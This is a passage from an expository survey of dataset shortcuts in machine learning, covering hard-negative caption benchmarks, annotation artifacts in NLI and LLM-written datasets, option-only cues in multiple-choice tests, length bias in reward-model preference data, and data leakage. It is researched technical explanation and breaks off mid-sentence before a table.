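Some benchmarks test whether a model understands how the parts of a scene fit together. The model sees a picture and must choose between a correct caption and a *hard negative*, a wrong caption that differs only slightly. People usually wrote the correct captions, while a program made the wrong ones by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, which produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse". In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from existing benchmarks to two "blind" models, which saw only the text. One scored plausibility and the other grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks, one of the blind models beat all 17 CLIP models tested. On a task about object attributes, for example, the plausibility model chose correctly 82.6% of the time and the best CLIP model 63.4%.

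Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrote each correct caption into a fluent, sensible wrong one.
2. People removed any that happened to fit the picture.
3. The two blind models scored both captions in each pair, and the researchers placed the pair on a grid according to the two differences in score. For every pair favouring the correct caption by some amount, they kept one favouring the wrong caption by about the same amount.

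The last step reduced both blind models to about 50%, the score for guessing, on the 7,512 remaining examples. Other text models scored higher. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grammar model from step 3 averaged 52.7%, two models from the same family about 68%, and a different language model, Flan-T5-XL, 79.5%.

Their best blind model averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for a standard CLIP. Further training on captions from COCO, the dataset that supplied SugarCrepe's correct captions, had raised its average from 79.0%. In effect, it could partly distinguish captions by COCO's writers from ChatGPT's. It did particularly well when ChatGPT had added something to the caption, perhaps because the wrong caption is then the longer one. The benchmark was harder to solve without the picture when ChatGPT had replaced one object with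 another, where CLIP scored 90.9% and the best blind model only 71.6%.

Hard negatives can also teach a shortcut if people train on them. Hsieh and colleagues gave CLIP further training with wrong captions made by the old rules, then tested it on the same type of caption and on the closest type in SugarCrepe. The table compares it with a CLIP model that had the same training without hard negatives:

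| Hard negatives in training | Accuracy on the same type | Accuracy on SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| A word replaced | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Two words swapped | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| "No" or "not" added | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

The last row is the clearest case, because a model can reach 99.5% by rejecting any caption that contains "no" or "not", and almost none of the improvement carried over to captions without those words. The smaller gains in the other rows may be partly real, though SugarCrepe's own biases make that hard to judge.

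Newer benchmarks have had the same problem. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) screened wrong captions for plausibility, then added a separate balancing step because a text-only bias might remain. In *HNC* (2026), a text-only model scored 53.1% on human-annotated captions, where guessing gives 50%, so the bias is much smaller than SugarCrepe's.

### Choosing better negatives

Torralba and Efros suggested adding negatives from other datasets. In the boat example, suppose the 1,000 pictures of empty water come from a second dataset, B, that has no boats:

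| | Boat | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, water | 900 | 100 |
| Dataset A, no water | 100 | 900 |
| Dataset B, water | 0 | 1,000 |

Water alone now predicts boats poorly, but a model that can recognise the source can reject everything from B and still use water within A. That rule is right for 2,800 of the 3,000 pictures (93%), whereas the original water rule was right for 90% of A. The new negatives have therefore added a second shortcut without removing the first. Adding data from a second hospital with fewer sick patients can have the same effect. Including boats from B in the right proportion would remove the second shortcut. The 2011 experiment avoided the problem by using pooled negatives only for testing.

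The other remedy from 2011, *hard-negative mining*, which Torralba and Efros credit to Mark Everingham, uses an existing classifier to find difficult negatives. A boat classifier that relies on water will pick out empty lakes along with real boats. People then remove the real boats by hand, so nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand. The result is tuned to the classifier that did the search, a drawback noted in 2011 that also applies to SugarCrepe's balancing. If the positives come from elsewhere, a model can also learn to separate them from the mined negatives by source. Keeping the real boats as extra positives would reduce this problem.

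*Source matching* takes both classes from the same place and processes them in the same way, as in the third COVID-19 dataset. For generated images, the matching has to cover each file's whole history. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) put every image through the same JPEG save, which removes the difference in format. But a real photograph that was already a JPEG has then been compressed twice, and the generated image only once. Grommelt and colleagues give this as one reason randomly compressing the training images does not fully remove the bias. Random compression worked for Ricker and colleagues' first detector, but both classes in that case had started out uncompressed.

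Generating each fake from a real photograph gives a closer match. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, compared three training sets:

| Generated images in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from descriptions of the real photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Made from the real photographs themselves | 94.7% | 81.4% |
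| The same, plus versions with parts repainted | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Closer matching raised accuracy by almost 20 points but AUC by only about one. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks images, so the first detector already ranked real and generated images fairly well, and matching mainly moved scores to the correct side of the cut-off. Most of the improvement in ranking came from the repainted versions.

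Matching also has drawbacks. It usually shrinks the dataset, and *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that making every fake with one generator exposes the detector to only that generator's traces. Matching also doesn't remove shortcuts within a source. If all the pictures come from one photographer who photographed boats at sea and everything else on land, the sources match perfectly, but a classifier can still use water to identify boats.

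Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking correct and wrong captions from a single source, and scoring them in groups, as the Winoground benchmark does. Each group has two pictures and two captions, and each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other. A blind model, which sees only the captions, picks the same one for both pictures, so it gets one picture wrong however strange either caption sounds. Such groups are laborious to make, and Winoground has only 400.

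## Label bias and annotation artifacts

Even when positive and negative examples come from the same source, their labels or the way people wrote them can mislead a model. Researchers use "label bias" and "annotation bias" for three different problems. Torralba and Efros used "label bias" to mean poorly defined categories, such as "grass" and "lawn", where two annotators can disagree without either being wrong. In medical imaging, it can mean labels that are wrong more often for one group of patients than for another. In language datasets, the problem is often that the wording of text written by annotators reveals the label, even when every label is correct.

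### Categories without clear boundaries

An ill-defined category can produce a shortcut if annotators define its boundary differently and the model can infer from an example who labelled it. Suppose two teams each photograph 100 lawns, and one team labels all its photos "grass" while the other labels all its photos "lawn". No feature of the lawns distinguishes the two labels, but a model can predict all 200 correctly from differences between the teams' cameras.

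Language datasets have a similar problem with degrees of likelihood. *Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the *hypothesis*, relates to another, the *premise*. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. In the JOCI dataset, people instead rated each hypothesis from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). To use JOCI for NLI, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, converted 1 to contradiction, 2 to 4 to neutral, and 5 to entailment. But "very likely" is weaker than "follows", and counting 4 as entailment too would change many labels even though the annotators' ratings stayed the same.

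The remedy is to redefine the categories, for example by merging "grass" with "lawn" or by writing a rule for borderline cases. The label-transfer method for driving datasets does something similar after labelling. Asking more people to label each picture shows where a definition is unclear, but a majority vote between "grass" and "lawn" only records which word that group prefers.

### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

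In other labelling errors, a right answer exists but the annotator missed it. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) give the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another. They call this an annotation disparity, one of three causal types of bias in their scheme.

To measure how much underdiagnosis of one group harms disease classifiers, researchers simulated it by relabelling 25% of the group's positive cases as negative in medical datasets. Each dataset had one to three attributes that could define the groups, giving eleven dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all twenty against the original labels.

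They also trained classifiers to predict the group from the image. The AUC of such a classifier measures *subgroup separability*, how easily a model can read group membership from the image:

| Dataset | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (eye photographs) | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | | | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
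| MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

For the five pairs with an AUC below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost accuracy, and the loss grew as separability rose. The other group was mostly unharmed.

The explanation starts from the law of total probability. For an image x, a label y and a group a,

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

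The first factor is how the label depends on the image within each group, and the second is how strongly the image reveals the group. For example, suppose 60% of patients with a certain kind of image have the disease. In the correctly labelled group, 60% of these images have a positive label. In the other group, where a quarter of diseased patients are labelled healthy, only 0.75 × 60% = 45% do. If the groups are equally large and the image reveals nothing about group membership, the model learns the average, 52.5%. With a cut-off of 50%, it still diagnoses the disease in all these patients. If the image reveals the group, the model can learn 60% for one group and 45% for the other, and it then classifies these patients as healthy in the mislabelled group.

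A model that cannot tell the groups apart is protected from label bias only if most of the labels it averages are right. If the mislabelled group made up 90% of patients, the average would be 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 60% = 46.5%, and the model would miss the disease in both groups.

The unaltered group lost accuracy in one case, MIMIC split by sex, where separability was highest. Jones and Glocker think the model learned a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer examples for each rule.

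The formula predicts the overall pattern, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the number of pairs might suggest. All six pairs above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all five below it are eye or skin images, so other differences between these image types could contribute to the pattern. A real loss would also be harder to detect on PAPILA, where even the AUC for predicting the group had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs, compared with 0.02 or less elsewhere.

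Label bias is hard to detect when the test set has the same bias. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but the 50 mildest cases are labelled healthy. A model that reproduces these labels has 100% accuracy on the test set but misses a quarter of the ill patients. A model that finds all 200 has 95% accuracy, because its 50 extra diagnoses count as errors. Someone choosing between the two by test accuracy would pick the worse model. Reporting accuracy separately for each group does not help, because each group's score is based on the same faulty labels.

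The remedy is to relabel the data, starting with the test set, because judging any other repair requires correct test labels. Jones and Glocker did not try relabelling, but their models trained on the original labels show that perfectly correcting the training set would have recovered the accuracy lost on chest X-rays and made no measurable difference on the eye and skin images. Relabelling needs better evidence than the first annotator had, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis, because a second annotator with the same habits would repeat the same mistakes.

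### Guessing the answer from half the question

Annotators can also reveal the label through the text they write. To build the NLI dataset SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photograph's caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The worker's entailment hypothesis said that there were at least three people. The neutral one added a motive, that the woman was supporting her family, and the contradiction said that she was *not* taking money for the sticks.

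All three labels are right, but other workers used the same tricks. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always giving the most common label, which is right for 34.3% of SNLI's test examples, but it was right for 67.0%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues independently got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network.

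The words that gave away each label suggest how workers saved time. "Animal" and "outdoors" indicated entailment, because replacing "dog" with "animal" is an easy way to write something that must be true. "Tall" and "sad" indicated neutral. "Nobody" and "sleeping" indicated contradiction, the latter because a sleeping person cannot be doing what the caption describes. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words, counting punctuation marks as words, were neutral. The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits, because their example of an entailment was "There are animals outdoors" and their example of a contradiction had pets sitting on a couch.

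Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full NLI model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but the model still got most of the hard examples right, so it must also have learned something about how the two sentences relate.

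Poliak and colleagues ran the hypothesis-only test on ten datasets, comparing the network with a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The network beat the baseline by the most on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets where people had written the hypotheses. In the other eight, software had generated or selected most of the hypotheses, and on four of these the network did no better than the baseline. But human writing is not the only source of such cues. On one of the eight, which was built from templates, the network scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a system that could use the premise was 80.6%.

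A model can also succeed without the premise for legitimate reasons. For example, one science dataset includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model can already know is true. A high hypothesis-only score shows that the premise is often unnecessary, but finding out why takes further analysis.

A model may also leave a cue in the data unused. *UNMASK* tested this by editing examples to remove a cue while preserving the relation between the two sentences, then checking whether the model's prediction changed. Of ten cues in MultiNLI, a BERT classifier used nine and a RoBERTa classifier used six. Three cues that only BERT used were signs of contradiction.

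### Datasets written by language models

Language models now write many of the examples that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of its training premises. The accuracy of a BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses, which an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists for each writer, was higher on all three new datasets than on SNLI:

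| Writer | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

The last column comes from checking 300 examples per dataset by hand. GPT-4's dataset had the most accurate labels and the worst artifacts, which is good evidence that label errors and artifacts are separate problems. Correcting its remaining label errors would hardly affect the words that give away the label.

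The models reused the same words far more than people did. GPT-4 used "swimming" about 16,000 times, 92% of them in contradictions, so the word appears in roughly one in three of its contradictions. In SNLI, "sleeping", the most common word that signals contradiction, appears in about one in thirty. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the machine-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Some of the words that signaled a label, such as "There" and "Someone", came from the example in the instructions.

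Hypotheses written by people and by language models share some artifacts. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. Testing on a dataset by a different writer would therefore miss much of the problem. All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the generated hypotheses, so a newer model with quality control may produce fewer artifacts.

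More recent evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the wrong options | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mostly authors of human exams | 25% | 39% |
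| MMLU-Pro | As above, plus GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% |
| YourBench version of MMLU | A language model, which also wrote the questions | 25% | 61% |

MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten to make the test harder. If a model could recognise all the added options as machine-written and did as well on the remaining four as on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to its actual 41%. This is only a plausible explanation for the score, because the two benchmarks also differ in their questions. If it is correct, MMLU-Pro has negative-set bias too, because the right answers and many of the wrong ones come from different writers.

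These scores show that the options contain cues, but a model that can read the question may not use them. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same small model without training it on the task, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Answering a multiple-choice item without seeing the question can take skill. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Another might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and answer that. Their tool prompts models to guess the missing question and counts a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. Its results matched those of human annotators on 82% of the items they checked. *Test-Time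 Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise concludes that accuracy from the options alone is not enough to call a dataset flawed.

### Length and lists in preference data

Companies train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which a person or a model compares answers to the same request and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. The cues in preference data are properties of the answers, such as length or bullet points, that correlate with being chosen.

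*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a widely used collection in which annotators chose between two answers. When only one answer contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. These figures don't show whether annotators liked the lists or whether the answers with lists were better in other ways.

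If longer answers in a dataset happen to be more complete, people may choose them for that reason, and length is then an artifact in correctly labelled data. The labels are biased if people pick the longer answer even when it is no better. To separate the two cases, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. They compared these judgements with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork.

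The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often, so calling this preference a shortcut would require a reason to overrule what people want. For jargon and vagueness, however, the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Averaged over five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the models' choices. The models were therefore rewarding some features that people, on balance, slightly disliked. But the rewritten answers exaggerate each feature, so people may object to them more than they would to ordinary jargon.

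Studies differ on how much length matters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had a stronger association with people's choices than any other feature examined. But a model based on all the features correctly predicted only 54.8% of people's later choices between two answers from the same chatbot, against 50% by chance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the human preference for longer answers as consistent but modest. *PIKA* (2025) studied a synthetic dataset in which a reward model chose among five answers. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five was chosen 30.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.

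Even a modest cue can do harm, because training a chatbot against a reward model can amplify it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that this training turned a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data into a much larger one. In medicine, length can also distract people from safety. The clinical answers that won comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) were systematically longer, and people's preferences were negatively associated with the safety-critical scores.

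In one subset of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, *UNMASK* found that length and heavy formatting mostly marked the rejected answer. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals almost perfectly marked one side of the comparison. *UNMASK* did not test whether any reward model uses these cues, but a model that had learned to favour long answers would do badly on the first subset.

One way to reduce length bias is to balance the data so that long and short answers win equally often. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when Bu and colleagues tried this in 2025, it weakened the link between length and reward, but it also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on requests where people wanted a longer answer. Balancing treats length as irrelevant to every request, although a detailed plan needs more words than a date.

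Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected answer to include it, keeping the original winner. After training on these examples, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the new examples penalised lists even though people also preferred them. It also rose for flattery, which the models had already favoured less than people did. The method therefore requires checking human preferences on each feature before training against it.

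### Whether every telltale word is an artifact

The giveaway word "sleeping" is clearly an artifact because it has no special connection with contradiction. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a much broader rule, that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. For example, a film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but the word can also appear after "not" or in sarcasm, so understanding it requires reading the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how reviewers tend to write without learning how words combine.

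Formally, they call a task a *competency problem* if every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels and a feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a word, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

They model human bias as selective rejection. Imagine 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "amazing", from which a contributor discards a fraction r of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among the rest is

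p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this leaves 100 positive and 50 negative reviews, so 67% are positive. Collecting more reviews the same way doesn't change that share. More annotators can help if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they share a habit or follow the same example in the instructions.

The model leads to a statistical test. If a word appears n times and p̂ is the share of those examples with a given label, compute

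z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. A word counts as an artifact if z is too large to be chance. Gardner and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01 and divided it by the 28,000 words they tested, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. A word that appears 100 times must then go with one label about 57% of the time to count, but a word that appears 10,000 times needs only about 36%.

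Earlier studies had looked mainly for words very strongly associated with one label. The new test also detected common words with slight associations, including "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" (entailment). Gardner and colleagues checked whether a model trained on SNLI had learned these associations by giving it single words. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was one of the 50 words with the highest z for that label than when it was one of the 50 with the lowest. Single words are strange inputs, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect in a normal sentence could differ.

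The test measures how certain a correlation is, not how useful it is to a model. Since the threshold falls as n grows, a large enough dataset will contain many "artifacts" that barely improve on guessing.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the rule condemns too much. He imagines reviews with three parts, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "delicious", and identifies three ways in which a part can correlate with the review's sentiment:

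- Reviewers may simply like pizza more than sushi.
- Negation ("wasn't") may be more common in reviews of one sentiment.
- Positive adjectives may be more common in positive reviews, as they will be unless writers use negation in a perfectly balanced way.

The last two are connected, as some invented numbers show. Suppose writers either say what they mean directly ("was delicious") or negate the opposite ("wasn't disgusting"). The first two columns give the share of each kind of review that contains no negation:

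| Positive reviews without negation | Negative reviews without negation | Reviews with a positive adjective that are positive | Reviews with negation that are negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, which resembles ordinary writing, "delicious" predicts a positive review. The second row removes that correlation, but now "wasn't" predicts a negative review. Both correlations disappear only in the last row, where half of all reviews use negation. People don't write that way, and a grammar with more rules would need even more coincidences like this to remove every correlation. Almost every real dataset will therefore break Gardner and colleagues' rule, including datasets that aren't biased in any ordinary sense.

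Eisenstein instead asks whether changing a word should change the label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of a review, so a correlation between "pizza" and praise is a threat because it can vanish in a city that prefers sushi. Replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, so a correlation between "delicious" and praise is legitimate. He recommends concentrating on words that correlate with the label even though changing them should not affect it. Finding these words requires knowledge of the task, because they can't be identified from correlations alone.

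This criterion works well for separating "pizza" from "delicious" but poorly for negation in SNLI, the most famous artifact. Adding "not" to a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a contradiction, so changing that word *should* affect the label. Eisenstein admits that neither approach gives a reason to object to a correlation with negation while accepting one with adjectives.

*UNMASK* found words in two collections of film reviews that strongly predicted sentiment, with average odds ratios of about 5. Editing out such words while keeping the review's sentiment hardly changed a BERT classifier's predictions, and none of the 13 words or patterns it could test had a significant effect. The classifier therefore did not depend on any one of them, although it may still have relied on sentiment words as a group. The experiment used a single training run for each collection.

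Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting reviews can make good use of the word "amazing", whose meaning depends on context. Their rule is for datasets meant to test whether a model understands language, where a high score based on isolated words would not show understanding. For a system used on ordinary reviews, Eisenstein's criterion is the more practical guide to what needs fixing.

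### Filtering and rewriting

Annotation artifacts come from the mix of inputs, so clearer categories and corrected labels won't remove them. One repair is to delete the examples whose labels the artifact reveals, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can reverse an artifact instead of removing it. For example, if "no" usually appears in contradictions and a filter deletes all of those, "no" remains only in entailment and neutral examples, so a model can use it to rule out contradiction. The deleted examples may also contain knowledge a model needs, such as that a dog is an animal.

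A gentler filter worked better. Gardner and colleagues examined the SNLI examples on which a model's predictions had fluctuated during training. After they balanced the labels, this subset was 24% the size of the original dataset, and far fewer words failed their test in it than in a random sample of the same size. Earlier work had found that models trained on such examples also generalised better.

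A dataset filtered using one shortcut detector may still contain shortcuts that another can find. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, leaves out questions that models could answer from the options alone when prompted. Without the questions, a classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained to look for cues scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

Another repair is to edit examples and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, edits remove single-word correlations if they change the label half the time. Suppose 67% of the reviews containing a word are positive, and the edits leave that word in place. Reversing half the labels makes the positive share 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 33% = 50%.

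Real edits matched this prediction fairly well. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits involving the median word changed the label, and almost none of the words in the edited questions failed the test. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many artifacts as the originals. This is probably because an editor who makes a positive review negative replaces "amazing" with "awful", which links the same words to the same labels.

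Multiple-choice questions can be rewritten more directly. In one example from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, a model answered without seeing the question by choosing the only option that was not a kitchen item. It could no longer do this after the researchers made the options similar in kind. But new options can also introduce label errors. Balepur and colleagues found that the machine-written options added to make MMLU-Pro harder were sometimes implausible and left some questions with more than one correct answer.

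Chandak and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how closely each grading method agreed with a reliable rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models got credit for answers they could not produce without the options. Matching answers with a small model scored 0.97. The method works only for questions specific enough to have a single correct answer, however phrased, so many existing questions would need filtering or rewriting first.

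## Data leakage

Like an annotation artifact, *leakage* inflates a model's measured score. It occurs when the model relies on information that will not be available when it is in use, or when the training and test data are not kept separate.

The KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, produced a famous case in 2008. It asked teams to find breast cancer in mammograms and gave them training data from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had the disease. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe how they noticed that the patients' ID numbers predicted cancer:

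| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

All 18 cancer patients in the last row had IDs below 4,870,000, a range that contained only three healthy patients. Flagging everyone in that range and the first row picks out 275 patients, including more than 90% of those with cancer, without using any mammograms. The pattern also held in the contest's test data, and Rosset and colleagues won after adding the IDs to their model. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more positive cases.

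### Leaked features and leaked evaluation

The ID number is a *leaked feature*, an input that a model can learn to use. A rule based on it is a shortcut because the rule would fail at a clinic that numbers its patients differently. The ID number is similar to the hospital markers on X-rays, but it is a column in a table. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) also connects leakage with the Clever Hans effect.

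Testing on held-out data from the same source doesn't expose a leaked feature, because the held-out data contains it too. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) points out that a model that relies on a leaked feature can look accurate in every internal test and still be impossible to deploy. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients took drugs for it. People without a diagnosis don't yet take the drugs, so a model that relied on this feature would tend to classify them all as healthy.

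Whether a feature is leaked depends on the task. If the low IDs belong to patients whom doctors sent to a cancer hospital because they had cancer, the ID is a consequence of the diagnosis and a model shouldn't use it. If they belong to patients from a region where cancer is more common, Rosset and colleagues consider the information legitimate, although it would be better to give the model the region itself.

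With *leaked evaluation*, the model may be sound and only its score is wrong. Suppose a researcher trains ten models that all have a true AUC of 0.80, and the test set measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be

0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.83

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. Reporting that score overstates performance by 0.03. The winning model is still as good as the other nine, and it uses the same features as it did before anyone tested it, so there is no shortcut to remove.

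Leakage therefore belongs only partly in a list of shortcuts, though some errors both teach the model a shortcut and inflate its test score. *Target encoding* replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the share of positive labels among the rows in that category. If someone computes these shares before splitting the data, each row's own label contributes to its own feature. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, tried this with categories assigned at random, which cannot predict anything. A logistic regression still learned to rely on the feature, and its test AUC rose by 5.87 percentage points when each category had about two rows and by 0.61 when it had about fifty. A single label makes up roughly half of the average in the first case and a fiftieth in the second.

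### Sorting by input and by stage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of leakage, which is information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. The paper divides leakage into illegitimate features, such as the drugs in the hypertension study, and illegitimate training examples, such as a copy of a test patient's record in the training set. This is close to the distinction between leaked features and leaked evaluation, although an illegitimate example can also change what the model learns.

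Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage by where in a study the error occurs. They distinguish eight types in three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | Researchers report accuracy on the examples they trained on |
| | Preprocessing on both sets | They duplicate rare cases before splitting the data, so copies land on both sides |
| | Feature selection on both sets | They choose the genes that best predict a disease in all patients, then test on some of those patients |
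| | Duplicates | The original dataset lists the same case twice, once on each side of the split |
| Illegitimate features | No subtypes | Drugs for hypertension help to predict hypertension |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | A model meant to forecast trains on data from after the test period |
| | Non-independence | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, though the study is about new patients |
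| | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases |

The second group has no subtypes because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan count the last type, sampling bias, as leakage and include the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues under it, though they acknowledge that earlier work did not count sampling bias this way. They reason that it has the same cause as the other types, a spurious correlation between features and outcome, and the same effect, an inflated score. On this definition, leakage overlaps with both selection bias and capture bias. The autism example has an inflated score but no obvious spurious correlation, since leaving out the hardest cases makes the test easier without giving the model a misleading cue. Adding borderline cases to the test set would correct that score, but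 no change to the test would stop the pneumonia networks from using the hospital as a cue.

The 2023 paper counted 294 affected studies in 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which included 648 studies in 30 fields, drawn from 41 papers, when last updated in May 2024. The total is a lower bound, because most of the reviewers behind it read only the published papers, not the code. It is also a poor measure of how common leakage is, since the list includes only papers that found errors. The counts also depend partly on judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in a preprint with the same title, counted all 62 studies in one radiology review as affected, while the current table counts 16 of them.

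Kapoor and Narayanan used civil war prediction as a case study. They found four papers reporting that complex models such as random forests clearly outperformed logistic regression, and all four had leakage. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two reused a dataset whose missing values had been filled in incorrectly, and one used features that were proxies for civil war. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

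### How much each error inflates a score

A list of types doesn't say which ones to worry about. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, sorts leakage by the mechanism that determines how large the inflation is, and measures it on 2,047 datasets. Each is a table of rows and columns with two classes to tell apart, and the median dataset has 1,901 rows and 18 features. The procedure is the same for most of the errors:

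1. Divide the dataset into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test set. This is *five-fold cross-validation*.
2. Repeat with the same parts and the same random seed, but with one deliberate error.
3. Subtract the clean AUC from the leaky one.

Because only the error differs between the two runs, the difference measures its effect on that dataset. The averages were:

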